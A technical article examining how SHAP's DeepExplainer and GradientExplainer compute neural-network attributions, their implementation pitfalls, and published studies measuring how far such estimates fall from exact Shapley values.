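The SHAP Python package has two explainers for neural networks. DeepExplainer implements DeepSHAP with a background set, and GradientExplainer implements expected gradients. Both return arrays called SHAP values, but DeepExplainer approximates marginal Shapley values and GradientExplainer estimates Aumann–Shapley values averaged over the background set. The README of SHAP 0.54.1, released in October 2026, still calls DeepExplainer's PyTorch support "preliminary".

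### DeepExplainer on TensorFlow models

SHAP's *deep_tf.py* contains the rules for TensorFlow. A copy from before version 0.45 (March 2024) has entries for about 50 types of operation. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list later changes to DeepExplainer, including support for the SELU activation, Keras 3 and a few PyTorch layers. The only DeepExplainer change listed for the 0.53 release candidate is the removal of some outdated warnings.

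To explain one input, DeepExplainer makes a copy of it for every background row and runs the copies and rows through the network as one batch. TensorFlow has a registry of gradient functions, one for each type of operation. DeepExplainer temporarily replaces functions in this registry with its own, uses TensorFlow to compute a gradient, and then restores the originals. It multiplies the gradient for each feature by that feature's change from the background row to the input, then averages over the rows.

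| Operation | Rule in the TensorFlow code |
|---|---|
| Sums, convolutions, average pooling, batch normalisation | Ordinary gradient |
| ReLU, ELU, sigmoid, tanh, softplus, exponential, square | Rescale |
| Products, quotients, and the larger or smaller of two values | Exact Shapley values for two players |
| Max pooling | Whole change in output to one position |
| Softmax | Split into exponentials, a sum and a quotient |
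| Embedding lookup | Whole change in the vector to the token's position |
| Anything else | Ordinary gradient, with no warning |

SHAP's code uses the Rescale rule for ReLU units, not RevealCancel. The rule switches to the ordinary gradient when a unit's input changes by less than one millionth.

The fallback in the last row can erase a feature's credit. The code reads its gradients from the background half of the batch, so it uses an unlisted operation's slope at the background row instead of at the explained input. If the activation in the earlier unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$ had no entry, the feature would get 0 instead of 2 at $x=12$ with a baseline of 0, because the slope at the baseline is 0. Attention layers have the same problem because they multiply batches of matrices, an operation missing from the list. For a product $ab$, the ordinary gradient at the background gives contributions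 of $\Delta a\,b_0$ and $\Delta b\,a_0$, which leaves $\Delta a\,\Delta b$ unassigned.

DeepExplainer uses Shapley equations for products, quotients and the larger of two values, but not for max pooling, although the README lists components "such as max, softmax, products, divisions". If the pooled output rises from the background row to the explained input, the code assigns the whole rise to the position with the largest value in the explained input. If the output falls, the code assigns the whole fall to the position with the largest value in the background row. For the earlier example, with inputs $(2,1)$ and baselines $(0,3)$, this gives $(0,-1)$, whereas the exact Shapley values are $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac32)$.

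The softmax rule can produce larger errors. The code subtracts the largest score before taking exponentials, separately for the explained input and the background row, although the developers wrote in a comment above it that they don't, because doing so "might mess up the attributions". Suppose a classifier's two scores are $(0,0)$ for the background row and $(1,\,0.01)$ for the explained input, so the first class's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.729.

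| | Credit to first score | Credit to second score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 0.231 | −0.002 |
| TensorFlow code | 0 | 0.229 |

After the subtraction, the first score is 0 in both runs, so it appears not to have changed. The second score therefore receives all of the attribution, although raising it makes the first class less likely. The attributions still add up to the change in probability. Explaining the scores that go into the softmax, instead of the probabilities that come out, avoids this error.

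Recurrent networks have caused outright failures in DeepExplainer. In a GitHub pull request, a contributor traced errors with LSTM models to TensorFlow 2's default mode, in which DeepExplainer failed to record which operations the network used. The contributor also found that TensorFlow 2 had introduced operations that needed new rules.

### DeepExplainer on PyTorch models

PyTorch networks consist of modules, such as convolution layers and ReLUs. DeepExplainer attaches a hook to each module, which records the module's values on the forward pass and can change its gradient on the backward pass. It identifies each module by its class name. If it has no rule for that name, it prints a warning and leaves the ordinary gradient in place.

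Some of these warnings are harmless. Identity and Flatten only pass values on or rearrange them, so their ordinary gradients are already correct. SHAP's developers added them to the list of recognised modules in 2025, in versions 0.48 and 0.49. Other warnings point to real errors. A user in PyTorch Forums' *Question about `Warning unrecognized nn.Module`* got warnings for LayerNorm and GELU, both standard parts of transformers, and the release notes since then mention no rule for either. In *Problem with Shap Deep Explainer in fastai model*, the unrecognised modules were Flatten, which is harmless, and AdaptiveMaxPool2d, which is not linear. SHAP's list of bug reports, *Issues*, includes a 2024 warning for Chomp1d, a custom module. DeepExplainer can't determine from a custom module's name whether it is linear, so the user has to check.

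An activation called as a function, such as `F.relu(x)`, is more dangerous than an unrecognised module because the code prints no warning. There is no module to attach a hook to, so the code uses the ordinary gradient. Rewriting the network with `nn.ReLU()` modules fixes this.

Reusing one activation module in several places also causes errors, because the hook keeps only one set of values per module and each use overwrites the last. For example, in $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-2)$ at $x=3$ with a baseline of 0, the inner multiplier is 1 and the outer multiplier is ⅓, so the feature should get $3\times1\times\tfrac13=1$. If both ReLUs use the same module, the backward pass applies the outer multiplier twice and gives the feature only ⅓. Each activation therefore needs its own module, even though a ReLU has no weights.

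In-place activations, which save memory by overwriting their own input, can make DeepExplainer fail with an error. In the PyTorch Forums thread *Backward hook with shap.DeepExplainer on simple models with PyTorch*, a user reported this error for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. GitHub users reported the same problem with EfficientNetV2 and linked it to SHAP issue 3466. The usual fix is to set `inplace=False` on every activation, which doesn't change the network's predictions.

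### The additivity check

By default, DeepExplainer checks that the attributions satisfy completeness. For each explained input and output, the TensorFlow code calculates

$$\text{gap}=f(x)-\frac1{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}f(b)-\sum_i\phi_i$$

and stops with an error if any gap reaches 0.01 in absolute value. SHAP's *Releases* show that PyTorch models had no such check until version 0.43 in October 2023. Before that, a reused or unrecognised module could distort the total without causing an error.

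The tolerance doesn't depend on the scale of the output. If a model's predicted probabilities are all below 0.01, attributions of zero for every feature would pass. A model that predicts house prices in dollars could fail because of rounding alone, since standard 32-bit numbers near 300,000 are about 0.03 apart. The error message includes sensible advice to compare the gap with the scale of the model's outputs.

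Some users turn the check off, as one developer on GitHub did in a project's tests after warning that the values might then be inaccurate. If the gap is more than a rounding error, it is safer to find the operation that causes it. Running the explainer on shorter and shorter pieces of the network usually locates it. The split between features can be wrong even when the check passes, as in the softmax example above, where the gap is zero.

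### GradientExplainer

GradientExplainer uses the network's ordinary gradients, so it needs no special rules and works with any differentiable operation. For each explained input, it averages 200 draws by default, each with a random background row and a random position on the line between that row and the input. If the user sets `local_smoothing` above its default of 0, it also adds Gaussian noise with that standard deviation to the explained input before each draw. In the blog post *背景知识*, e0hyl matches these three random choices to variables in the source code's loop. SHAP's documentation shows that users can fix the random seed and that `shap_values` has no additivity check. Running it twice with different seeds gives a quick idea of the sampling noise.

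According to the SHAP README, expected gradients gives approximate SHAP values if the features are independent and the model is linear between each background row and the explained input. But linearity along that line is not enough, because the Shapley value also uses hybrid inputs away from it. In the earlier example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$, the model is linear along the line, but the gradient-based values still differ from the Shapley values.

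Both explainers can attribute a prediction to a hidden layer instead of the input. In PyTorch, the user passes the pair `(model, layer)` and gets attributions for the values entering that layer. SHAP's *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet (PyTorch)* does this for an image classifier, using images as the background set. The README's Keras example instead starts by converting the images to hidden activations.

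This difference can change the result, because a straight line between two images usually becomes a curve in the hidden layer. Suppose a hidden unit computes $h=x^2$, the network outputs $h^2$, and $x$ goes from 0 to 1. The slope with respect to $h$ is $2h$, which averages ⅔ over even steps in $x$ and 1 over even steps in $h$. Only the second average equals the change in output. Users who want completeness at a hidden layer should therefore treat the rest of the network as the model and the hidden activations as its inputs.

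### Similar names in other packages

Captum, Meta's interpretability library for PyTorch, has counterparts to both explainers. DeepLiftShap averages DeepLIFT attributions over a set of baselines. Captum's DeepLIFT code supports only the Rescale rule and a limited set of activations, and it can't access the operations inside PyTorch's built-in recurrent layers.

GradientShap is Captum's version of expected gradients. Captum describes it as adding white noise to the input before each draw, but the noise has a default standard deviation of 0. The number of draws matters more. GradientShap takes 5 by default, while SHAP's GradientExplainer takes 200. For the earlier example $x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, the sum of the attributions has a standard deviation of 0.40 with 5 draws and 0.06 with 200. An analyst who runs both packages with default settings could easily mistake this sampling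 noise for a difference between the methods.

In R, the innsight package accepts models from several deep-learning libraries and converts them to its own format. Its *Expected Gradients* manual page gives GradSHAP as another name for the method. The package's DeepSHAP function can be more misleading because, when called without reference data, it computes attributions against a single baseline of zeros, as *test DeepSHAP* in the package's test code shows. This is ordinary DeepLIFT, which approximates baseline Shapley values rather than marginal ones. By default, innsight also leaves out the network's last activation, so it explains a classifier's score where another package might explain the probability. Koenen and Wright compared innsight's results with those of the Python packages, which is a good test of the code but doesn't measure how close any of the packages come to exact Shapley values.

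*ONNXExplainer* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for networks stored in ONNX, a format for moving models between software frameworks. Zhao and colleagues wanted to deploy a model and its explanations as one file, which SHAP can't do because it relies on TensorFlow or PyTorch to calculate gradients. Their tool has rules for more than 25 operations and includes both Rescale and RevealCancel. Its results are averaged DeepLIFT attributions, although Zhao and colleagues call them Shapley values. The results can differ from SHAP's wherever the tool uses RevealCancel.

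ONNXExplainer is also faster than SHAP. With five background rows, SHAP runs the network on those rows and on five copies of the input being explained. ONNXExplainer runs the network on that input once and stores the results for the background rows in advance. Zhao and colleagues report speed improvements of up to 500 percent on four image classifiers, which makes larger background sets practical.

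| Function | What it calculates | Setting to check |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP DeepExplainer | Rescale, averaged over the background set | Unlisted operations |
| Captum DeepLiftShap | Rescale, averaged over the baselines | Supported activations |
| innsight DeepSHAP | DeepLIFT, averaged over reference data | Zero baseline if there is no reference data |
| ONNXExplainer | DeepLIFT, averaged over reference data | Rescale or RevealCancel |
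| SHAP GradientExplainer | Expected gradients | 200 draws |
| Captum GradientShap | Expected gradients | 5 draws; noise |
| innsight ExpectedGradient | Expected gradients | Number of draws |

### Choosing the background and the inputs

The documentation for SHAP's DeepExplainer recommends 100 to 1,000 random background rows, with computation growing in proportion to their number. The standard error of the estimated average prediction falls with $1/\sqrt N$ and its variance with $1/N$, although the documentation gives $1/\sqrt N$ for the variance. If a model's predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 100 random rows has a standard error of 0.03, and 1,000 rows reduce it to about 0.01. The additivity check can't detect this sampling error because both sides of the comparison use the same rows.

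The background set determines what each prediction is compared with, as the mortality examples showed. The older TensorFlow code also accepts a function that creates a separate background set for each explained input. This would suit DNA, where shuffled copies of the explained sequence make natural baselines. With such a function, the user has to turn off the additivity check, because the code doesn't store the average prediction that the check needs.

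Text models need extra care because their inputs are token IDs, and a number halfway between two IDs has no meaning. The TensorFlow code attributes the effect of the whole change in a token's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the network, to the token's position. In PyTorch, the user can explain the layer after the embedding and add up the attributions for each token's coordinates. GradientExplainer then calculates gradients at points between embeddings, which usually don't correspond to any real token.

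The sum of the Shapley values of a token's embedding coordinates is generally not the token's own Shapley value. Suppose the output is $e_1e_2x$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are two coordinates of one token's embedding, $x$ is another feature, and all three go from 0 to 1. Each coordinate has a Shapley value of ⅓, so the token's total is ⅔. If the token is a single player, it and $x$ get ½ each. An analyst who wants to know what happens when whole tokens are replaced needs the calculation that treats each token as a single player.

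### Testing the attributions on your own model

A user can compare either explainer with sampled Shapley values in a few lines of code. The function below works for a PyTorch model with tabular inputs. It replaces the feature values in the background rows with those of the explained input, in random order, and records each change in the average output.

```python
import numpy as np
import torch

@torch.no_grad()
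def sampled_shapley(f, x, B, groups, orders=200, seed=0):
    rng = np.random.default_rng(seed)
    gains = np.zeros((orders, len(groups)))
    for k in range(orders):
        z = B.clone()
        before = f(z).mean().item()
        for g in rng.permutation(len(groups)):
            z[:, groups[g]] = x[groups[g]]
            after = f(z).mean().item()
            gains[k, g] = after - before
            before = after
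    return gains.mean(0), gains.std(0, ddof=1) / np.sqrt(orders)
```

Here `x` is the explained input, `B` is the background set, and `f` returns the chosen output for each row. Setting `groups` to `[[0], [1], [2], ...]` treats every feature as its own player. The function returns the estimates and their standard errors. With 30 features, 50 background rows and 200 orders, it evaluates the network on about 300,000 rows for each explained input, which is practical for a small network.

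The comparison is fair only if both methods use the same background rows and explain the same output, with the network in evaluation mode so that dropout is off. Some of SHAP's sampling explainers use a random subset of a large background set, so the background rows may differ between methods. SHAP's developers added a log message about this only in version 0.52. KernelExplainer's `link="logit"` option converts probabilities to log-odds, which changes the output being explained.

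A user can compute exact Shapley values for six groups of features by replacing the random orders with all 720 possible ones. Summing DeepExplainer's attributions within each group gives only a rough comparison, because the sums can differ from the group values even if every attribution is correct, as the token example shows. A cleaner test uses copies of the explained input in which only six features take their values from the background rows. With these copies as the background set for both methods, the 720 orders give exact values for the six features, and all other features should get zero. DeepExplainer's errors will often be smaller in this test than with the full background set, because fewer features change.

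Five or ten inputs are enough to reveal a large problem, especially if some have unusual predictions. If DeepExplainer's values differ from the sampled values by many standard errors, adding background rows won't remove the difference. The user should first look for unsupported operations and then try explaining the score before the softmax. GradientExplainer also has sampling noise, so the user needs to rerun it with several thousand draws before attributing a difference to bias.

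## How far do the estimates fall from exact or sampled Shapley values?

Few published studies have run this kind of test. They cover small networks, mostly with fewer than 20 inputs, because exact enumeration is practical only at that size. Backward-pass methods generally had larger errors than a sampling method with enough evaluations. The size of these errors is harder to determine because the studies use different error measures, several publish only plots, and one set of numbers may partly reflect a software fault.

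### Measuring the distance

The most common measure is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is in the same units as the network's output. For attributions $a_i$ and exact Shapley values $\phi_i$ it is

$$\mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(a_i-\phi_i)^2}.$$

For the earlier threshold unit, where Rescale gives $(0.4,0.1)$ and the exact values are $(0.25,0.25)$, the RMSE is 0.15.

Spearman's rank correlation compares only how the estimates and the Shapley values order the features. It is 1 if the two orders match, near 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Doubling every estimate doesn't change it. But tiny errors can scramble the order of features whose Shapley values are nearly equal, so a low rank correlation doesn't always mean a large error.

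When the yardstick is a sampled value $\hat\phi_i$, its noise adds to the measured error:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(a_i-\hat\phi_i)^2\bigr]=(a_i-\phi_i)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i).$$

If a method's measured RMSE is 0.05 and the sampled Shapley values it is compared against have noise of 0.03, the method's true RMSE is about 0.04. The noise adds the same amount to every method's squared error, so good and bad methods look more alike.

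*HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) could measure this sampling noise directly on images, because its network computes the exact Shapley values for each of its predictions. On handwritten digits, the sampled values had an RMSE of 0.017 after 5,000 iterations and 0.012 after 10,000, close to the expected fall by a factor of $\sqrt2$. On CIFAR-10, the errors were 0.007 and 0.004.

### Three networks from 2019

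In 2019 Ancona and colleagues knew of no exhaustive evaluation of how well the fast methods approximate Shapley values in neural networks. They compared methods on three networks to test their own algorithm, DASP, which passes probability distributions over coalitions through a network. They measured the estimates against baseline Shapley values, with a baseline of zero for every feature.

| Task | Network | Inputs | Yardstick |
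|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of Parkinson's disease, on a scale of 0 to 176 | Fully connected | 18 | Exact values for 100 patient records |
| Finding short patterns in DNA | Two convolutional layers, average pooling, one dense layer | Sequences of 200 letters | Sampled values for 50 sequences, about 800,000 iterations each |
| Recognising handwritten digits | LeNet-5: two convolutional layers with max pooling, three dense layers | 784 pixels | Sampled values for 50 images |

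The comparison included integrated gradients, DeepLIFT with each of its two rules, and occlusion, which sets one feature at a time to zero and records how much the output drops. Ancona and colleagues plotted each method's RMSE and rank correlation but gave no table of values, so readers can compare the methods but can't get precise error figures.

On the Parkinson's network, DASP came closer to the exact values than any of these four methods, even when it used only a few coalition sizes. Sampling also became more accurate than the four methods, but needed many more network evaluations than DASP to do so. The gap was similar on the digits, where the backward-pass methods gave noisier maps and occlusion seemed to credit some areas of the image too much and others too little. In their discussion, Ancona and colleagues don't rank the four methods against each other on these two networks.

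On the DNA network, the best backward-pass results came from the combination that Shrikumar and colleagues had recommended, with Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the dense layer. Only DASP and the sampling methods did better. This comparison with Shapley values fills a gap in the original DeepLIFT experiments, but it covers only one small network and one type of data.

DeepSHAP is missing from the plots because Ancona and colleagues considered it equivalent to Rescale when the baseline is fixed at zero. With one baseline there is nothing to average, and DeepSHAP applies the Rescale rule to nonlinearities with one input. This argument works for the Parkinson's network, which consists of weighted sums and activations, but is weaker for the digit network because versions of DeepSHAP handle max pooling differently. Elsewhere in the paper, Ancona and colleagues call DeepSHAP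 a variant of RevealCancel, which would make it different from Rescale.

The zero baseline can also make the errors in the digit results look smaller. In the usual coding, black is 0, and about four fifths of the pixels in a typical digit are black. These pixels match the baseline, so integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and occlusion all correctly give them zero. If four fifths of the errors are zero for this reason, the RMSE over the whole image is only about 45 percent of the RMSE over the remaining pixels.

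The precision of the sampled Shapley values used as the reference for the digit images is also uncertain. Ancona and colleagues ran the sampling until it converged and report 6 million evaluations. That is about 150 random pixel orders per image if the figure covers all 50 images, or about 7,650 if it is for each image.

### One ReLU with four inputs

In 2019 Chen and colleagues tested the propagation rules alone on the four-input unit mentioned earlier,

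$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+100)$$

with a zero baseline and features between −1,000 and 1,000. RevealCancel with a split at the mean came closest to the exact Shapley values, followed by the original RevealCancel and then Rescale. The measure was the mean absolute difference, and as in the study by Ancona and colleagues, the results exist only as plots.

Two inputs from the same range illustrate where those gains come from.

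| | Input $(800,400,-300,-600)$ | Error | Input $(-200,-400,-600,-800)$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | (567, 317, −200, −383) | | (−25, −25, −25, −25) | |
| Rescale | (800, 400, −300, −600) | 158 | (−10, −20, −30, −40) | 10 |
| RevealCancel, split at zero | (533, 267, −167, −333) | 42 | (−10, −20, −30, −40) | 10 |
| RevealCancel, split at mean | (533, 267, −167, −333) | 42 | (−17, −33, −21, −29) | 6 |

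For the first input, the unit is on in both the baseline run and the explained run, so Rescale treats it as linear. But either negative feature can switch the unit off if it is added before the positive ones, and it then lowers the output by only 100. RevealCancel captures most of this effect because it evaluates the unit with only the negative group present. Splitting the features at their mean contribution, 75, produces the same two groups as splitting at zero.

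For the second input, any one feature is enough to switch the unit off. Whichever feature is added first lowers the output by the full 100, so each has a Shapley value of −25. All four contributions are negative, so the original RevealCancel puts them in a single group and gives the same answer as Rescale. Splitting the contributions at their mean creates two groups, each worth −50, and removes part of the error. The remaining error comes from dividing each group's credit in proportion to the size of the contributions.

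If all four features are positive, the unit never switches off and every rule is exact. The average improvement therefore depends on the mix of inputs, and it would change with a different range or a constant other than 100. Chen and colleagues used Rescale for much of their other work and wrote that RevealCancel needed more empirical evaluation.

### Numbers from ShapNets

Two papers about networks whose Shapley values take little computation include tables of DeepSHAP's error. Both papers measured DeepSHAP on their own unusual designs, so the results are limited evidence about its error on ordinary networks.

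Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021), in *Shapley Explanation Networks*, built ShapNets, which combine many small modules that each calculate exact Shapley values for a few inputs. Their error measure was

$$\frac{\sum_i|a_i-\phi_i|}{n\sum_i\phi_i}.$$

The sum in the denominator is the change in output from the baseline. Multiplying a reported error by the number of inputs therefore gives the total absolute error as a multiple of that change. For classifiers, Wang and colleagues averaged the error over the classes, weighting each class by its predicted probability. The table gives results for their Shallow and Deep ShapNets, in that order.

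| Data | Inputs | Yardstick | DeepSHAP | Kernel SHAP, 77 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast proteins | 8 | Exact | 0.516, 0.307 | 0.013, 0.015 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | Kernel SHAP, $2^{16}$ samples | 0.058, 0.120 | 0.022, 0.037 |
| Synthetic function | 16 | Kernel SHAP, $2^{16}$ samples | 3.88, 3.71 | 0.004, 0.005 |

DeepSHAP was less accurate than a short run of Kernel SHAP in all six comparisons. The Yeast comparison is the clearest because it uses exact Shapley values as the reference, but it is also easy for Kernel SHAP, since 77 samples is nearly a third of the 256 possible coalitions. For breast cancer, the reference values came from a longer run of Kernel SHAP, which may share some of the shorter run's errors.

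DeepSHAP's errors are surprisingly large. On the Deep ShapNet for Yeast, the absolute errors add up to about 2.5 times the change in output. An average of ratios can be this high if a few inputs barely change the output, because the denominator is then close to zero. That explanation doesn't fit the synthetic function, though, which is

$$f(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{16}x_i+\sum_{i=1}^{16}x_i^2$$

plus some noise, with every feature between −½ and ½. The product can never exceed 0.000016, so the function is almost exactly a sum of squares. The sum averages 1.33 and seldom comes near zero. If the baseline is the all-zeros input, a good estimate should be easy here, yet DeepSHAP's errors add up to about 60 times the change in output.

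A software fault could explain some of this. A ShapNet runs each of its inner networks on several combinations of present and absent inputs during a single prediction. Wang and colleagues worked in PyTorch, where SHAP's DeepExplainer mishandles reused modules and at the time had no additivity check. If they used DeepExplainer and the inner networks processed the combinations one at a time, the explainer could have returned badly wrong attributions without warning. Checking whether the attributions sum to the change in output would show whether this happened.

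For untrained Deep ShapNets, DeepSHAP's average error of 0.00003 is misleading because positive and negative errors cancel. The standard deviation over 100 trials was 5.2, but it could be at most about ten times the average if no errors were negative. The printed formula divides by the change in output without taking its absolute value, so the error is negative when an input lowers the output. The same cancellation could make the averages for the trained classifiers too low.

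Wang and colleagues also timed the methods on a CPU, using untrained networks with 16 features. DeepSHAP took between 41 and 64 percent as long as Kernel SHAP with 77 samples. DeepSHAP's backward pass saves little time on networks this small, and Kernel SHAP is probably the better choice for them, but the saving grows with the number of features.

### Numbers from HarsanyiNet

The other table comes from Chen, Lou and colleagues, who trained HarsanyiNets on three tabular datasets and calculated exact Shapley values by enumeration, with a zero baseline. For each input they took the RMSE of the estimates over its features, then averaged over the inputs. They compared DeepSHAP with FastSHAP, a separate network trained to predict Shapley values in one forward pass.

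| Dataset | Inputs | DeepSHAP | FastSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 12 | 0.701 | 0.270 |
| Yeast proteins | 8 | 1.311 | 0.467 |
| TV news commercials | 10 | 0.758 | 0.526 |

FastSHAP was closer on every dataset, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.8. The table doesn't give the size of the Shapley values, so we can't tell whether an error of 0.701 is large. It would be small if typical values were around 10 and very large if they were around 0.5. The RMSE of a trivial estimate, such as one that gives every feature an equal share of the change in output, would have provided a baseline.

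HarsanyiNets are also an especially hard case for backward-pass methods. Each hidden unit is active only if all the inputs it depends on are present, so a unit with several inputs produces only joint credit, which these methods divide differently from the Shapley value. Suppose a unit outputs $x_1+x_2$ if both features are present and 0 otherwise, and the explained input is $(3,1)$. Whichever feature is added last adds the whole output of 4, so the exact Shapley values are $(2,2)$. A method that follows only the weighted sum gives $(3,1)$. If it also applies DeepSHAP's product rule to the on-off gates, it can give $(2.5,1.5)$. The size of the error therefore depends on both the method and the operations the software supports.

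Both papers tested DeepSHAP on the Yeast data, but their figures, 0.307 to 0.516 on a ShapNet and 1.311 on a HarsanyiNet, aren't comparable because the networks and the measures both differ. The figures therefore don't show that DeepSHAP is three or four times less accurate on a HarsanyiNet.

### Removing one feature at a time

Occlusion is a useful comparison because it needs only one network evaluation per feature, plus one for the original input. *Scalable, Axiomatic Explanations of Deep Alzheimer's Diagnosis from Heterogeneous Data* (2021) tested it on 100 synthetic clouds of 16 points, each shaped like an X or an I. The classifier was a PointNet, a network designed for sets of points, and the baseline was zero.

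| Method | Evaluations per input | Mean squared error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 17 | 16.13 | 0.32 |
| Sampling | 512 | 0.034 | 0.54 |
| Sampling | 32,000 | 0.0008 | 0.95 |

Occlusion's RMSE is about 4, compared with 0.18 for the shorter sampling run. A PointNet takes the maximum of each internal feature over all the points, so when one point is removed, another can often take its place. Occlusion removes points one at a time, so it misses what they contribute together. One error measure isn't enough to judge an estimate, because the shorter sampling run has a squared error nearly 500 times smaller than occlusion's but still orders the points only moderately well.

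The study didn't include integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or DeepSHAP in this table. The results support the finding by Ancona and colleagues that occlusion is a poor substitute for Shapley values, but they don't show whether a backward-pass method would have done better on the same network.

### Comparisons from 2025

Recent papers have compared Shapley-based explanations on newer tasks, but they provide less evidence about the error of backward-pass estimates than readers might expect from their titles. In *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods*, Lamens and Bajorath (2025) found that different ways of calculating Shapley values gave distinct distributions of feature importance for highly accurate predictions, and that the explanations agreed little.

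Lamens and Bajorath used several kinds of machine-learning model to predict whether chemical compounds are active against various biological targets. Their result shows that an accurate model doesn't guarantee a stable explanation. It doesn't measure DeepSHAP's error, because two methods can disagree even without approximation error if they use different baselines, treat dependent features differently or explain different outputs.

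They recommend checking explanations for consistency with alternative methods. This is a sensible way to detect problems, but methods that share an approximation can agree and still be wrong, as Rescale, RevealCancel and integrated gradients are in the threshold example. At least one of the alternatives should therefore be a sampling method or an exact calculation.

In *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025) compared DeepSHAP and Kernel SHAP on four fully connected networks with 13, 40, 80 and 233 binary inputs. They were testing a new way to split a function into main effects and interactions, and described the attributions as in qualitative agreement. For each network, they plotted ten features for one randomly chosen test input. They normalised the contributions and used their own method to pick the features,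 so the plots would not reveal an error in overall scale or a large disagreement about the features left out.

The dataset for the smallest of these networks contains all 8,192 possible combinations of 13 binary features. An analyst could therefore calculate exact baseline Shapley values from the network's predictions on the existing data, then report DeepSHAP's RMSE over thousands of inputs.

### Baselines, architectures and current models

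The accuracy of DeepSHAP and integrated gradients varies with the model. They are most accurate for models that respond almost linearly, which probably explains the close match with Kernel SHAP for the ore-grinding optimiser. They are least accurate for networks like HarsanyiNet, which consist largely of interactions.

RevealCancel outperformed Rescale in both tests where the researchers compared the rules and commented on the difference, one on the DNA network and the other on a single ReLU. These results are encouraging, but they aren't enough to predict how much RevealCancel would help in a deep network trained on other data.

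How the error depends on the baseline is almost unexplored. The studies that measured a backward-pass method's error each used a single baseline for every explanation, and none of them tried several to see how the error changed. Users of the SHAP library usually average over a background set instead. Write $a^b$ for the attributions against baseline $b$ and $\phi^b$ for the exact values. By the triangle inequality,

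$$\Bigl\|\frac1{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}(a^b-\phi^b)\Bigr\|\;\le\;\frac1{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\|a^b-\phi^b\|.$$

The error of the averaged attributions can't exceed the average of the single-baseline errors, and it will be smaller if errors from different baselines partly cancel. DeepSHAP with a background set could still be less accurate than the published figures if zero is an unusually easy baseline for a particular network, because the average error over realistic baselines would then be larger.

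LeNet-5 dates from 1998, and none of the networks with a measured DeepSHAP error is a transformer. Attention, softmax and LayerNorm add the sources of error described earlier. The older results are evidence that substantial errors occur, but they don't measure the size of errors in current models.

Exact tests are possible even on large inputs if only a few features are varied. For images, Chen, Lou and colleagues picked 12 variables in the foreground and kept all the others at their original values, which left only 4,096 coalitions to evaluate. They used this to check HarsanyiNets and ShapNets, but it would work equally well for DeepSHAP on a transformer, with 12 tokens or groups of tokens as the players. *Verified SHAP* (2026) may extend exact tests to more features by computing provable upper and lower bounds on a network's Shapley values. A test with 12 players can expose a large error,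 but it can't rule one out for the full input, because it never evaluates coalitions in which the other features are absent.

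## Can another algorithm get closer on an ordinary network?

Besides sampling, two algorithms can give better estimates than a backward pass. Both use a network's internal weights and work on networks that weren't designed to be explainable. Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP) came closer to the Shapley values than the backward-pass methods in a 2019 comparison by Ancona and colleagues, who developed it. VeriSHAP, the algorithm from *Verified SHAP*, calculates lower and upper bounds that always contain the exact value, and narrows them until they meet or time runs out.

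### DASP: one average for each coalition size

A feature can join a coalition of anywhere from 0 to $n-1$ others, and Shapley's formula gives each of these sizes the same total weight, $1/n$. The Shapley value is therefore

$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{|S|=k}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{|S|=k}\bigl[v(S)\bigr]\Bigr),$$

where $S$ is a random coalition of $k$ other features. Nothing is approximate yet, but each expectation can cover a huge number of coalitions. With 18 features, there are 24,310 ways to choose 8 of the other 17. DASP replaces all of them with a single pass through the network, in which each unit carries a mean and a variance instead of one number.

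The first layer is the easiest part. With a baseline of zero, an absent feature adds nothing to a weighted sum, and a present feature $\ell$ adds $w_{\ell j}x_\ell$ to unit $j$. Let $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ be the mean and variance of these contributions over the $M=n-1$ other features. For a random coalition of $k$ of them,

$$\mathbb{E}[z_j]=\theta_j+k\mu_j,\qquad \mathrm{Var}[z_j]=k\,\sigma_j^2\,\frac{M-k}{M-1}.$$

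The variance falls to zero when $k=M$, because only one coalition contains every other feature. Both formulas are exact. DASP then assumes that $z_j$ follows a Gaussian distribution with this mean and variance, which is reasonable when the sum has many terms and none dominates. To add feature $i$, it raises the mean by $w_{ij}x_i$ and keeps the variance the same.

(The pseudocode that Ancona and colleagues printed uses $n$ instead of $M$ in the last fraction. It therefore leaves a variance of $\sigma_j^2$ when all the other features are present and nothing is random.)

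### Passing means and variances through the network

For the later layers, DASP borrows a method that Gast and Roth (2018), in *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks*, developed to estimate how uncertain a network's predictions are. An affine layer, which takes weighted sums and adds constants, turns means $\mu$ and variances $v$ into

$$\mu'=W\mu+\theta,\qquad v'=(W\circ W)\,v,$$

where $W\circ W$ is the weight matrix with every entry squared. Convolutions and average pooling follow the same rule.

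A ReLU is harder because it turns every negative value into zero, so its output is no longer Gaussian. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019), which uses the same technique, explains the usual solution. It replaces the output's distribution with the nearest Gaussian, which is the one with the same mean and variance. Write $\sigma=\sqrt v$, and let $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ be the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The new mean and variance are

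$$\mu'=\mu\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)+\sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),\qquad
v'=(\mu^2+v)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)+\mu\sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)-\mu'^2.$$

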